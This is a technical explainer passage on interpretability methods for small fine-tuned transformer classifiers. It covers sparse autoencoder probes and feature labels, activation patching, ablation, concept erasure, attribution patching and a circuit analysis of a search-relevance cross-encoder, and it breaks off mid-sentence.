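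SAE probes can look better than baselines simply because they see more tokens. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of data sets. When the SAE probes instead used each feature's highest value over all tokens, as Dugan and colleagues' detectors do, they won on 19.6% against baselines that still saw only the last token. Letting the baselines learn how to combine tokens cut this to 8.7%. Dugan and colleagues' main comparison has no plain probe on the original Gemma's activations, so their good results on unfamiliar texts may come mostly from leaving Gemma's weights unchanged rather than from the SAE.

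SAEs can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but simpler methods may reveal them too. On a data set of human and AI-written text, one SAE feature separated the classes fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. They could have found this shortcut without an SAE, because the ordinary logistic regression also responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

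Nobody has repeated this comparison on small fine-tuned classifiers, where an SAE trained on the task's own texts might do better. But for a property the analyst can already name and label, a plain probe is the sensible first choice. An SAE makes more sense when the aim is to find candidate properties. Its individual features are also easier to inspect than a probe direction that combines several cues.

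### What a feature label rests on

A label such as "sports statistics" is an interpretation of a sample of texts, usually those that activate the feature most, and it can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The sample of features can also be too small. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) trained SAEs with 1,024 features on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT before and after fine-tuning, and concluded that later layers specialise in the task. Nadipalli interpreted each SAE using only its three most variable features. This choice favours task-related features, because fine-tuning increases variance along the directions that separate the labels.

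Dugan and colleagues had a language model describe each feature based on 10 documents. The model then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly each of 50 new documents would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Using the whole range of strengths matters because descriptions based on the strongest examples often fail on weak ones.

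The test also needs texts that don't activate the feature. Suppose the complaint classifier has a feature labelled "late delivery" that activates on 100 of 5,000 messages. The analyst reads 50 of those 100 and finds that 40 fit the label, which suggests 80 in total. The analyst then reads 200 of the 4,900 messages that don't activate the feature and finds that 6, or 3%, are about late delivery, which suggests another 147. The feature therefore activates on about 80 of 227 messages about late delivery, or 35%, so the label is much too broad.

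Dugan and colleagues find that automatic descriptions are systematically biased towards being too broad. For example, if a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will be "Tom" and will get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half their descriptions were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

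**Counterexamples.** Texts written for the purpose can separate the concept from the words that usually express it.

| Message | About late delivery? | Contains "late"? |
|---|---|---|
| My parcel arrived two weeks late. | Yes | Yes |
| My parcel took two weeks longer than promised. | Yes | No |
| I was late to notice your discount. | No | Yes |
| My parcel arrived on Monday. | No | No |

A feature for the concept should activate on the first two messages, and a feature for the word on the first and third. Translation is another useful test. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that detected mentions of living rooms almost perfectly in English text. It did not activate on the French phrase, and its score on French texts was not far above chance.

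*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on decoders with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those decoders with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models, so the problem may be less severe for classifiers the size of BERT. An analyst should still train an SAE on a copy of the classifier with random weights as a control, and another on pretrained BERT to see which features were there before fine-tuning.

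One measure did separate the models. If $q_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ of the vocabulary, the token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t.$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "refund" and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight words. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A low-entropy feature can still be important. A feature that responds only to "Falcon" would have an entropy of 0, but the complaint classifier may rely on it.

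Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or kept the feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The SAEs kept close to their starting points still had considerable room to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely different direction. The results show that standard scores distinguish poorly between good and bad SAEs, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

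**Retraining the SAE.** A feature that depends on the SAE's random starting weights is a poor basis for a claim about the classifier. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 k-sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer with different seeds. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. With $N$ other SAEs, the reappearance rate of feature $i$ is

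$$\hat r_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge0.7\Big\}.$$

The average rate was about 0.75. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement in a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of its features were shared across seeds. They also found that k-sparse autoencoders were less stable than those trained with an L1 penalty.

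In GPT-2, removing unstable features harmed the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Unstable features from different seeds still covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently, so they weren't pure noise.

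An SAE for BERT is small enough to retrain several times to see which features reappear. A feature that reappears in half of all retrainings would appear in all five of five retrained copies only 3% of the time. In a fine-tuned classifier, many features may point roughly along the direction that separates the labels, which makes matches easier to find. The analyst should therefore also compare the activations of matched features on the same texts before treating them as the same feature.

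## Testing by intervention what the classifier uses

The complaint classifier may ignore the name Falcon even if a probe detects it in the activations and a sparse feature for it reappears every time the analyst retrains the autoencoder. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. To intervene, the analyst runs a text through the classifier, overwrites part of an activation, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how the output changes.

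### Zeroing, averaging and patching

Ablation overwrites an activation with a value that doesn't depend on the text. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the average over many texts. The choice matters when the average is far from zero. Suppose a coordinate ranges from 9 to 11, averages 10, and adds half its value to the logit difference. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by about 5, while mean ablation changes it by at most 0.5. Most of the effect of zero ablation comes from removing a constant that the rest of the classifier depends on, rather than from removing differences between texts.

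Mean ablation can create unnatural activations too. If two coordinates are (1, 1) in some texts and (−1, −1) in the others, their average may be (0, 0), which occurs in no text. Later layers may respond to it in ways they never do in normal use.

Activation patching reduces this problem by copying the new value from a real text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. It takes three runs:

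1. Run "My Falcon arrived on Monday and works well" and save the activations.
2. Run "My Comet arrived on Monday and works well" and record the logit difference.
3. Run the Comet message again, overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved Falcon activation, and let the later layers recompute.

If $z$ is the complaint logit minus the other logit, the share of the name's effect that the patch recovers is

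$$R=\frac{z_{\text{patched}}-z_{\text{Comet}}}{z_{\text{Falcon}}-z_{\text{Comet}}}.$$

With $z=-3$ for Comet, $+1$ for Falcon and $0$ after patching, $R$ is 0.75. $R$ can exceed 1 or be negative when other parts of the network act in the opposite direction. Munigety measured 1.02 for one attention head in GPT-2 and a negative value for another. If the two messages have nearly the same logit difference, $R$ is unstable, and the raw change is safer to report.

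Three patches have known answers, so they make good checks on the code. Overwriting the name's position at layer 0 must give $R=1$, because the two messages differ only in that embedding. Overwriting the whole [CLS] activation at layer 12 must also give 1, because the head reads nothing else. Overwriting [CLS] at layer 0 must give 0. In the layers between, a rise in $R$ at [CLS] shows when the name's effect arrives there. (Path patching, which changes an activation only on its way to one chosen later part, can trace the route in more detail.)

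The analyst should also patch in the other direction, from Comet into Falcon. The table lists what one can conclude from each type of intervention, including concept erasure (removing a property from activations), which this section explains later.

| Intervention | If the output changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Later layers need the activation's usual level, its information, or both | The classifier can do without this activation on these texts |
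| Mean ablation | Differences between texts matter here, unless the average is itself unnatural | The classifier can do without those differences, perhaps because it has another copy |
| Patching | The difference between these two texts at this site affects the output | The difference has no effect here, or other activations make up for it |
| Concept erasure | The property, or something that shares its directions, affects the output | The output doesn't need the information that the method removed |

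### One cue in two places

Suppose the classifier records Falcon in two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 if the message names Falcon and 0 otherwise. The table gives the logit difference for three rules the classifier might follow. A positive value means "complaint".

| Rule | Neither copy | One copy | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3+4a+4b$ | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| $-5+4a+4b$ | −5 | −1 | +3 |
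| $-3+8\max(a,b)$ | −3 | +5 | +5 |

An activation is sufficient for a label if inserting it into a text produces that label, and necessary if removing it from a text loses the label. Each copy is sufficient but not necessary under the first rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the second, even though the rules differ only in their offset and each copy adds exactly 4 to the logit difference in both.

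Under the third rule, removing one copy from a Falcon message doesn't even change the logit difference. An analyst who ablated one coordinate at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the name. Removing both copies would reveal the mistake, as would inserting one copy into a Comet message. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but with redundant copies the information is also at the patched site.

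To measure how much the effect of one copy depends on the other, the analyst combines four runs:

$$I=z_{\text{both}}-z_{a\text{ only}}-z_{b\text{ only}}+z_{\text{neither}}.$$

This interaction is 0 for the first two rules and −8 for the third. Patching one site at a time generally leaves out some of the runs needed to calculate it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much of the output function this can leave undetermined when each site affects the next linearly and the output is a cubic polynomial of the sites' values. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 adjustable coefficients, and single-site patching leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions of the coefficient space undetermined (30%). With five sites, it has 56 coefficients, and 40 of the 56 dimensions are undetermined (71%).

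The same paper found that, in trained models, single-site patching usually gave only weak evidence about interactions, though it always gave some. In 171 of 185 runs on three decoders, the interaction suggested by the connection between two sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites changed together as when only one did. The interaction can still be small. For two connected heads in GPT-2, changing the earlier one altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of that effect's typical size.

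### Logits, flipped labels and accuracy

The same intervention can look large or negligible depending on the outcome measure. Suppose it lowers the logit difference of every message by 2:

| Correct label | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +6 | +4 | Still right |
| Complaint | +1 | −1 | Becomes wrong |
| Other | +1 | −1 | Becomes right |
| Other | −5 | −7 | Still right |

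Half the predicted labels flip, but accuracy stays at 75% because one new error replaces an old one. The logit difference shows the effect on all four messages. Its average can also hide changes because increases and decreases cancel, so the average size of the change should be reported as well.

Munigety's results show that features can affect a model's logits even when accuracy alone would suggest that they hardly matter. GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.73 higher than the other's. Ablating one sparse feature specific to a name cut this difference by about 0.7, but the model still chose correctly on 98% of the prompts with fifteen such features ablated together.

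The logit difference is the best main measure for explaining a mechanism. The share of flipped labels is more relevant for measuring how often a cue decides the outcome in practice. This share depends heavily on how close the texts already were to the decision boundary, so the same intervention will flip more labels if the classifier has many uncertain predictions.

These measures need a baseline, because overwriting 60 coordinates might disturb the output whichever 60 they are. In the random-set control, the analyst repeats the intervention on many random sets of the same size. A larger effect from the chosen set shows only that its coordinates matter more than average ones, which is a weak result if most coordinates have little effect. A stricter control also matches the random sets to the chosen set by layer and by how far the intervention moves the activation.

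### Erasing a property

A property may lie along directions that mix many coordinates, so ablating single coordinates won't remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing those directions and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on the resulting activations. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always predicting the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

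They applied it to the last layer of BERT, then had the model predict words it had seen in the input. The model's accuracy was 94% without any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
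| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt performance. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than random removal did. A property can therefore be useless for one task but slightly useful for another on the same model.

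Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and importance for the task, but this is weak evidence because it covers only six properties. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, and it agrees with what Ravichander and colleagues found in older networks.

The first row shows the main weakness of INLP. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, whatever the directions represent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with two methods that alter the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the linearly readable information with the smallest possible change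 to the activations. The table gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after the matching random removal.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

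With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT used those two. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three. These two methods also give a much smaller estimate of importance. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP.

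The proof behind LEACE rests on a simple condition. *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. The method therefore needs only to make the averages equal. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the LEACE formula simplifies to

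$$h_{\text{erased}}=h-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction measures how far $h$ leans towards one class, and the formula subtracts that amount of $\delta$.

Making the groups' averages equal can still leave information about the property. In the earlier "folded" example, delivery messages and the others both average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the topic detectable by a non-linear probe. Later MLP blocks are also non-linear, so they might use it too. *LEACE* also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn. This stops later layers from making the property linearly readable again, but they might still be able to use it.

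*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank texts when its average is the same for both groups. Suppose three Falcon messages score −1, −1 and 2, and three Comet messages all score 0. Both groups average 0, but labelling every message below −0.5 as Falcon and the rest as Comet classifies five of the six correctly.

The texts used to fit the eraser matter at least as much. In the complaint classifier's training data, every message naming Falcon is a complaint, so an eraser fitted on that data would remove much of the evidence for complaints along with the name. The analyst should fit it on pairs of messages that differ only in the name.

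That precaution may not be enough, because a classifier that has learned the shortcut may represent Falcon along the same direction that separates complaints from other messages. Erasing Falcon would then also make the classifier worse at detecting real complaints, so a drop in accuracy would be little evidence that it relies on the name. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that erases the property while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label, but this is impossible if the two directions coincide. Patching between Falcon and Comet versions of the same message avoids this problem because it changes the activations only in ways that swapping the name does.

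### AI-text detection in frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald combined patching, mean ablation and random controls in a study of AI-text detection. They left pretrained BERT unchanged and collected the [CLS] activations from all 12 layers, giving 9,216 coordinates per text, for human texts and texts from six generators. For each generator they used 7,500 texts, half of them human. They selected a small set of coordinates with an L1-penalised probe and used a separate probe on all 9,216 as the detector.

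When the selection was repeated 15 times with different splits and seeds, 45 to 62 coordinates per generator (less than 1% of the total) appeared in at least 12 runs. The full detector was 90.5% to 98.8% accurate, and a new probe trained on these coordinates alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate.

The patching experiment used the 53 to 92 coordinates chosen in each run. It replaced a human text's values at those coordinates with the values from an AI text in the same domain, such as news or books, and checked whether the detector's label flipped. It also made the swap in the opposite direction. A separate test, mean ablation, replaced the values at the chosen coordinates with their averages. The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped for chosen / random coordinates, and the accuracy lost under mean ablation.

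| Generator | Detector accuracy | Human to AI | AI to human | Points lost, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 1.23 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 3.13 / 0.32 | 2.41 / 0.33 | 0.11 |
| MPT | 97.2% | 1.52 / 0.14 | 1.36 / 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 1.73 / 0.12 | 1.35 / 0.14 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 1.07 / 0.11 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 8.15 / 0.79 | 5.74 / 0.77 | 1.06 |

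Swapping the chosen coordinates flipped 7 to 16 times as many labels as swapping random ones. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the chosen set is "sufficient" to drive AI predictions. They also conclude that the signal is redundant, because mean ablation has almost no effect except for Cohere.

Between 92% and 99% of human texts kept their label after the swap, which is hard to reconcile with calling the chosen coordinates "sufficient". Blicharz and Grunwald reply that the swap edits fewer than 1% of the 9,216 coordinates the detector reads, so the ratio of the flip rate to that for random sets is more informative than the raw rate. This explains why flips are rare, but the ratio shows only that the chosen coordinates have more influence than random ones. In Blicharz and Grunwald's worked example, one swap raised the detector's probability of AI authorship from 0.007 to 0.654. That text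 was one of only 47 out of 750 human texts (6%) that flipped with the same draw of donor texts.

Another experiment in the same paper supports a weaker version of the claim. The original detector was still about 82% to 97% accurate, depending on the generator, when all coordinates outside the stable set were set to their averages. The stable coordinates can therefore determine the label when the others are at their averages, but usually can't when the others come from a real text of the opposite class.

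Blicharz and Grunwald computed BERT's activations once, stored them, and made every swap in the stored vector. BERT did not recompute layers 4 to 12 after a change at layer 3, so the change had no effect on them. The results therefore show how the probe weighs its inputs, but not how BERT processes a text.

Because the probe is linear, one can work out the effect of a swap on paper. If $S$ is the set of chosen coordinates and $w_j$ the probe's weights, the logit changes by

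$$\Delta z=\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,(x_j^{\text{donor}}-x_j^{\text{target}}).$$

Exchanging the donor and the target only reverses the sign of the change, so the two directions of patching don't test sufficiency and necessity separately here. Predictions flip less often from AI to human than from human to AI. Blicharz and Grunwald attribute this to redundant signal in the unpatched coordinates, but it could equally be because AI texts lie farther from the decision boundary.

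The formula also helps explain the small effect of mean ablation. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the overall average lies halfway between the two class averages, so mean ablation moves the logit only half as far, on average, as a swap with the opposite class. Some of the remaining effect doesn't show up in accuracy because new errors and corrected ones cancel. The detector does appear to have redundant evidence, but less than the contrast between the two experiments suggests.

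The probe's choice of coordinates still gives evidence about what information frozen BERT makes available. Coordinates selected without any texts from a family of generators detected that family's texts with 76% to 94% accuracy, compared with 89% to 99.7% for all 9,216 coordinates. No single simple measure, such as average word length, explained more than 29% of the variance in any of the strongest coordinates.

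To study a fine-tuned detector's own computation, an analyst would have to overwrite [CLS] coordinates inside the model at one layer, rerun the layers above, and read the logits from the model's own head. In a 12-layer model this takes little compute.

### The layers that change most may not matter most

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that it can be misleading to choose where to intervene by looking for the layers that fine-tuning changed most. They fine-tuned four decoders, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on two data sets each for sentiment, question answering and translation. For every layer they measured the change in attention weights, the change in CKA, and how well the model's output layer could already decode the answer from that layer's activations.

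They estimated causal importance separately, scoring each connection between two parts of the network by how much the output would change if the connection instead carried its value from a corrupted text. For sentiment, they corrupted a text by masking its most emotional words. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and summed their scores by layer.

Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak but give no correlation coefficient.

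Patching the 400 connections tested the scores directly. For Yelp reviews, this cut performance by 81% to 85%, compared with 58% to 61% for 400 random connections. The chosen connections clearly matter more, although patching random ones already reduces performance severely. The test covers the 400 connections only as a group, so it doesn't confirm the ranking of the layers.

The finding is plausible because changes accumulate towards the last layers, and a layer that was already useful before fine-tuning may need little adjustment. The mismatch might be smaller in an encoder such as BERT, which the study doesn't include. Even so, a similarity profile can't replace an intervention, so the analyst should patch every layer of the complaint classifier, including those that barely changed.

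### Attribution patching: a fast estimate and its errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part of the network and every pair of texts. Attribution patching, the basis of the scores that Li and colleagues used, estimates all the effects on a text from one gradient calculation. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ now be the change that a patch would make to it. The exact effect and the estimate are

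$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient $\nabla_a M$, the slope of the logit difference at the current activation, stays the same along the whole change. This fails when a later function flattens out. Suppose a number passes through a tanh, as in BERT's pooling layer, and the head multiplies the result by 4. Patching the number from 2 to −2 changes the logit by −7.71, but the tanh is almost flat at 2, so the estimate is −1.13.

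*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to this kind of response in the later network. Earlier corrections had focused on curvature at the patched component. In three families of models, the curvature of the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Correcting an estimate with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

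They instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}}=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without computing all of $H$. In the tanh example, the extra term is −4.36, which improves the estimate to −5.49. For large changes, one can split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

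The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the first two tasks, the model must choose between two names, and in the third it must supply a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
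| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

The one-step correction doubled the error for Pythia because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. On the factual task, most of the error remained even after five steps.

Errors of this size can change which components an analyst decides to study. One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang look for such cases by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, 40% of all components exceeded this threshold, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

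A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the estimates for many components err in the same direction on a given text. The method patches a sample of components exactly, then shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch exactly the components with the largest estimates.

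Attribution patching is often unnecessary for a classifier the size of BERT. Patching each of the 144 heads for 500 pairs of messages takes 72,000 runs of a small network. Patching each of the 36,864 MLP units at the [CLS] position for the same pairs would take 18.4 million runs, so attribution patching is a useful first screen there. The analyst should then patch the highest-scoring units exactly, along with a random sample of the rest, because checking only the top units would miss any that the estimate wrongly ranked low.

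## Tracing a computation from input to score: search relevance and sentiment

Patching parts one at a time shows which ones matter, but not how they work together. In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) came close to fully explaining one small fine-tuned model that scores how well a document answers a search query.

The model, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, is a cross-encoder. Its input is the query and the document joined into one text, with [CLS] in front and [SEP] after each part. Its classification head turns the final [CLS] vector into a single logit, the relevance score. Search engines use such models to reorder documents that a faster method has found. MiniLM has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, like BERT-base, but only about 33 million parameters.

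### The formula used for comparison

BM25, the long-established ranking formula mentioned earlier, scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up a contribution from each query term $t$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\text{avgdl}\big)}.$$

The term frequency TF is the number of times the term occurs in the document. The inverse document frequency IDF is high for terms that few documents contain. $k_1$ controls saturation, which is how quickly further occurrences of a term add less to the score. $b$ controls the penalty for a document longer than the average document length, avgdl.

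Suppose a shop has 10,000 help pages, of which 2,000 contain "return" and 50 contain "kettle". In its simplest form, IDF is the logarithm of the total divided by the number of pages with the term, which gives 1.61 for "return" and 5.30 for "kettle". For the query "return kettle", with $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, two pages of average length might score as follows:

| Page | "return" | "kettle" | Score |
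|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 times | once | 5.30 × 1.00 = 5.30 |
| B | 5 times | 0 times | 1.61 × 1.77 = 2.86 |

Page A scores higher because "kettle" is rare, and because five occurrences of "return" count only 1.77 times as much as one. If page A were twice the average length, its score would drop to 3.76. A page about sending back a water boiler would score 0 because it contains neither word. A neural model can do better here if it recognises words with similar meanings.

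### One pair of documents for each part of the formula

Lu and colleagues started from 10,000 query-document pairs taken from MS MARCO, the collection of web searches on which the model was fine-tuned. They then made minimal pairs by changing each document in one respect:

| Part of BM25 | Original document | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Term frequency, same word | Quebec is a small city in Canada. | Add "Quebec." at the end |
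| Term frequency, similar word | Quebec is a small city in Canada. | Add "Toronto." at the end |
| Saturation | It is in Canada. It is fun. | Replace "It" with "Quebec" in one sentence after another |
| Length | Quebec is in Canada. | Add unrelated sentences, one at a time |

The added word also makes the document slightly longer and moves the closing [SEP], so the first two changes aren't fully isolated. Adding a neutral word to the original would fix this. Rarity has no pair of its own because it is a property of the word, not the document, so the team studied it through the embeddings instead.

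### Path patching in four runs

Activation patching measures a part's total effect on the output, whatever route that effect takes. Path patching measures the effect of one part, the sender, through one chosen later part, the receiver:

1. Run the original document and save all activations.
2. Run the changed document and save all activations.
3. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the changed document. Hold every other part at its saved original value, recompute only the receiver, and save the result.
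4. Run the original once more with the receiver's new value in place, let the later parts recompute, and measure the logit.

If the receiver is the logit itself, the third run already gives the answer.

Activation patching and path patching can give different results for the same head. Suppose the extra word changes one head's output, and one later head turns this change into +2 logits while another turns it into −2. Activation patching of the first head gives 0, whereas path patching gives +2 along one route and −2 along the other.

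Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logit, then for heads that fed into those. The main steps used 2,000 random pairs. At the first step, the effects for an added query word and for an added similar word had a correlation of 0.99 across heads, so the final layers handle both kinds of match in nearly the same way, though exact matches had larger effects.

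### From matching words to a score

The account is easier to follow forwards. Lu and colleagues count from 0, so head 10.1 is in the eleventh of the twelve layers.

Thirteen attention heads in layers 0 to 8 match words in the query to the same or similar words in the document. In these heads, the attention weight between two tokens has an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of their embeddings, compared with 0.13 in the other heads. Adding up a query token's attention weights over the document gives a soft term frequency, in which "Toronto" counts a little towards "Quebec".

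Saturation follows almost automatically from how attention works. If each of $n$ matching tokens has the exponentiated score $m$, and all other tokens together have $L$, the softmax gives the matches a total weight of

$$\frac{nm}{nm+L}=\frac{n}{n+L/m}.$$

This has the same form as the fraction in BM25. With $L/m=4$, one match gets a weight of 0.20, two get 0.33 and five get 0.56. Lu and colleagues found that attention to a repeated word rose sharply at its first occurrence and then levelled off. But any head that favours matching words would produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that training taught the model BM25 in particular.

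The paper's evidence on document length is inconsistent. According to the main text, attention falls as irrelevant sentences accumulate, but in the appendix it rises for both matching and other tokens, even though the relevance score falls.

The matching heads are important as a group. Mean ablation of all 13 lowered the average logit from 5.15 to −4.39 for documents with an added query word, and from −2.00 to −4.61 for those with an added similar word. A control with 13 other heads would have shown how much of these drops is specific to matching.

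**Spreading information within the query.** In heads 8.10 and 9.11, every query token gives most of its attention to one or two rare query words. The correlations between attention and word rarity are 0.78 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues conclude that these heads copy the matching information for rare words to the rest of the query. BM25 has no equivalent because it treats each query term separately.

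**Scoring.** Four heads in layer 10 then move the information from the query tokens to [CLS]. An earlier version of the study, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), gives figures for each:

| Head | Correlation of [CLS] attention with IDF | Average IDF, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.878 | 2.70 |
| 10.4 | 0.780 | 2.17 |
| 10.7 | 0.798 | 1.98 |
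| 10.10 | 0.206 | 1.46 |

Head 10.1 concentrates on the rarest words and head 10.10 on more common ones, so together they cover the query. The correlation for head 10.10 is weak but positive (0.206), so it does not show the negative association with rarity that the earlier version describes. The head's lower weighted average is better evidence that it favours common words.

Singular value decomposition splits the embedding matrix, the model's table of token embeddings, into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. Each pattern has one number per vocabulary entry. In the largest pattern, this number has a correlation of −0.71 with the word's inverse document frequency (IDF) in MS MARCO, a measure of rarity, so it accounts for about half the variance in rarity.

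To find out whether the model uses these numbers, Lu and colleagues edited them. For the query "computer science department number", one document repeated "computer" and another repeated "science". Making "computer" count as rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's and increased the attention from [CLS] to the word in head 10.1. Making it count as more common had the opposite effects. Both trends reversed slightly in places. The edits also scaled the numbers by factors of up to 40, well beyond their normal range.

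The same edit can lower the ranking of documents that contain offensive words. The team collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word into a document had raised its score. Lowering the word's stored rarity moved the altered document below the clean version in 80% of them.

### Rebuilding the score from the parts

If the account is right, a simple formula built from these parts should predict the model's scores. For query token $i$, let $r_i$ be its rarity according to the embedding matrix, and let $M_i$ be a weighted sum of its attention to the document in the 13 matching heads. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the form

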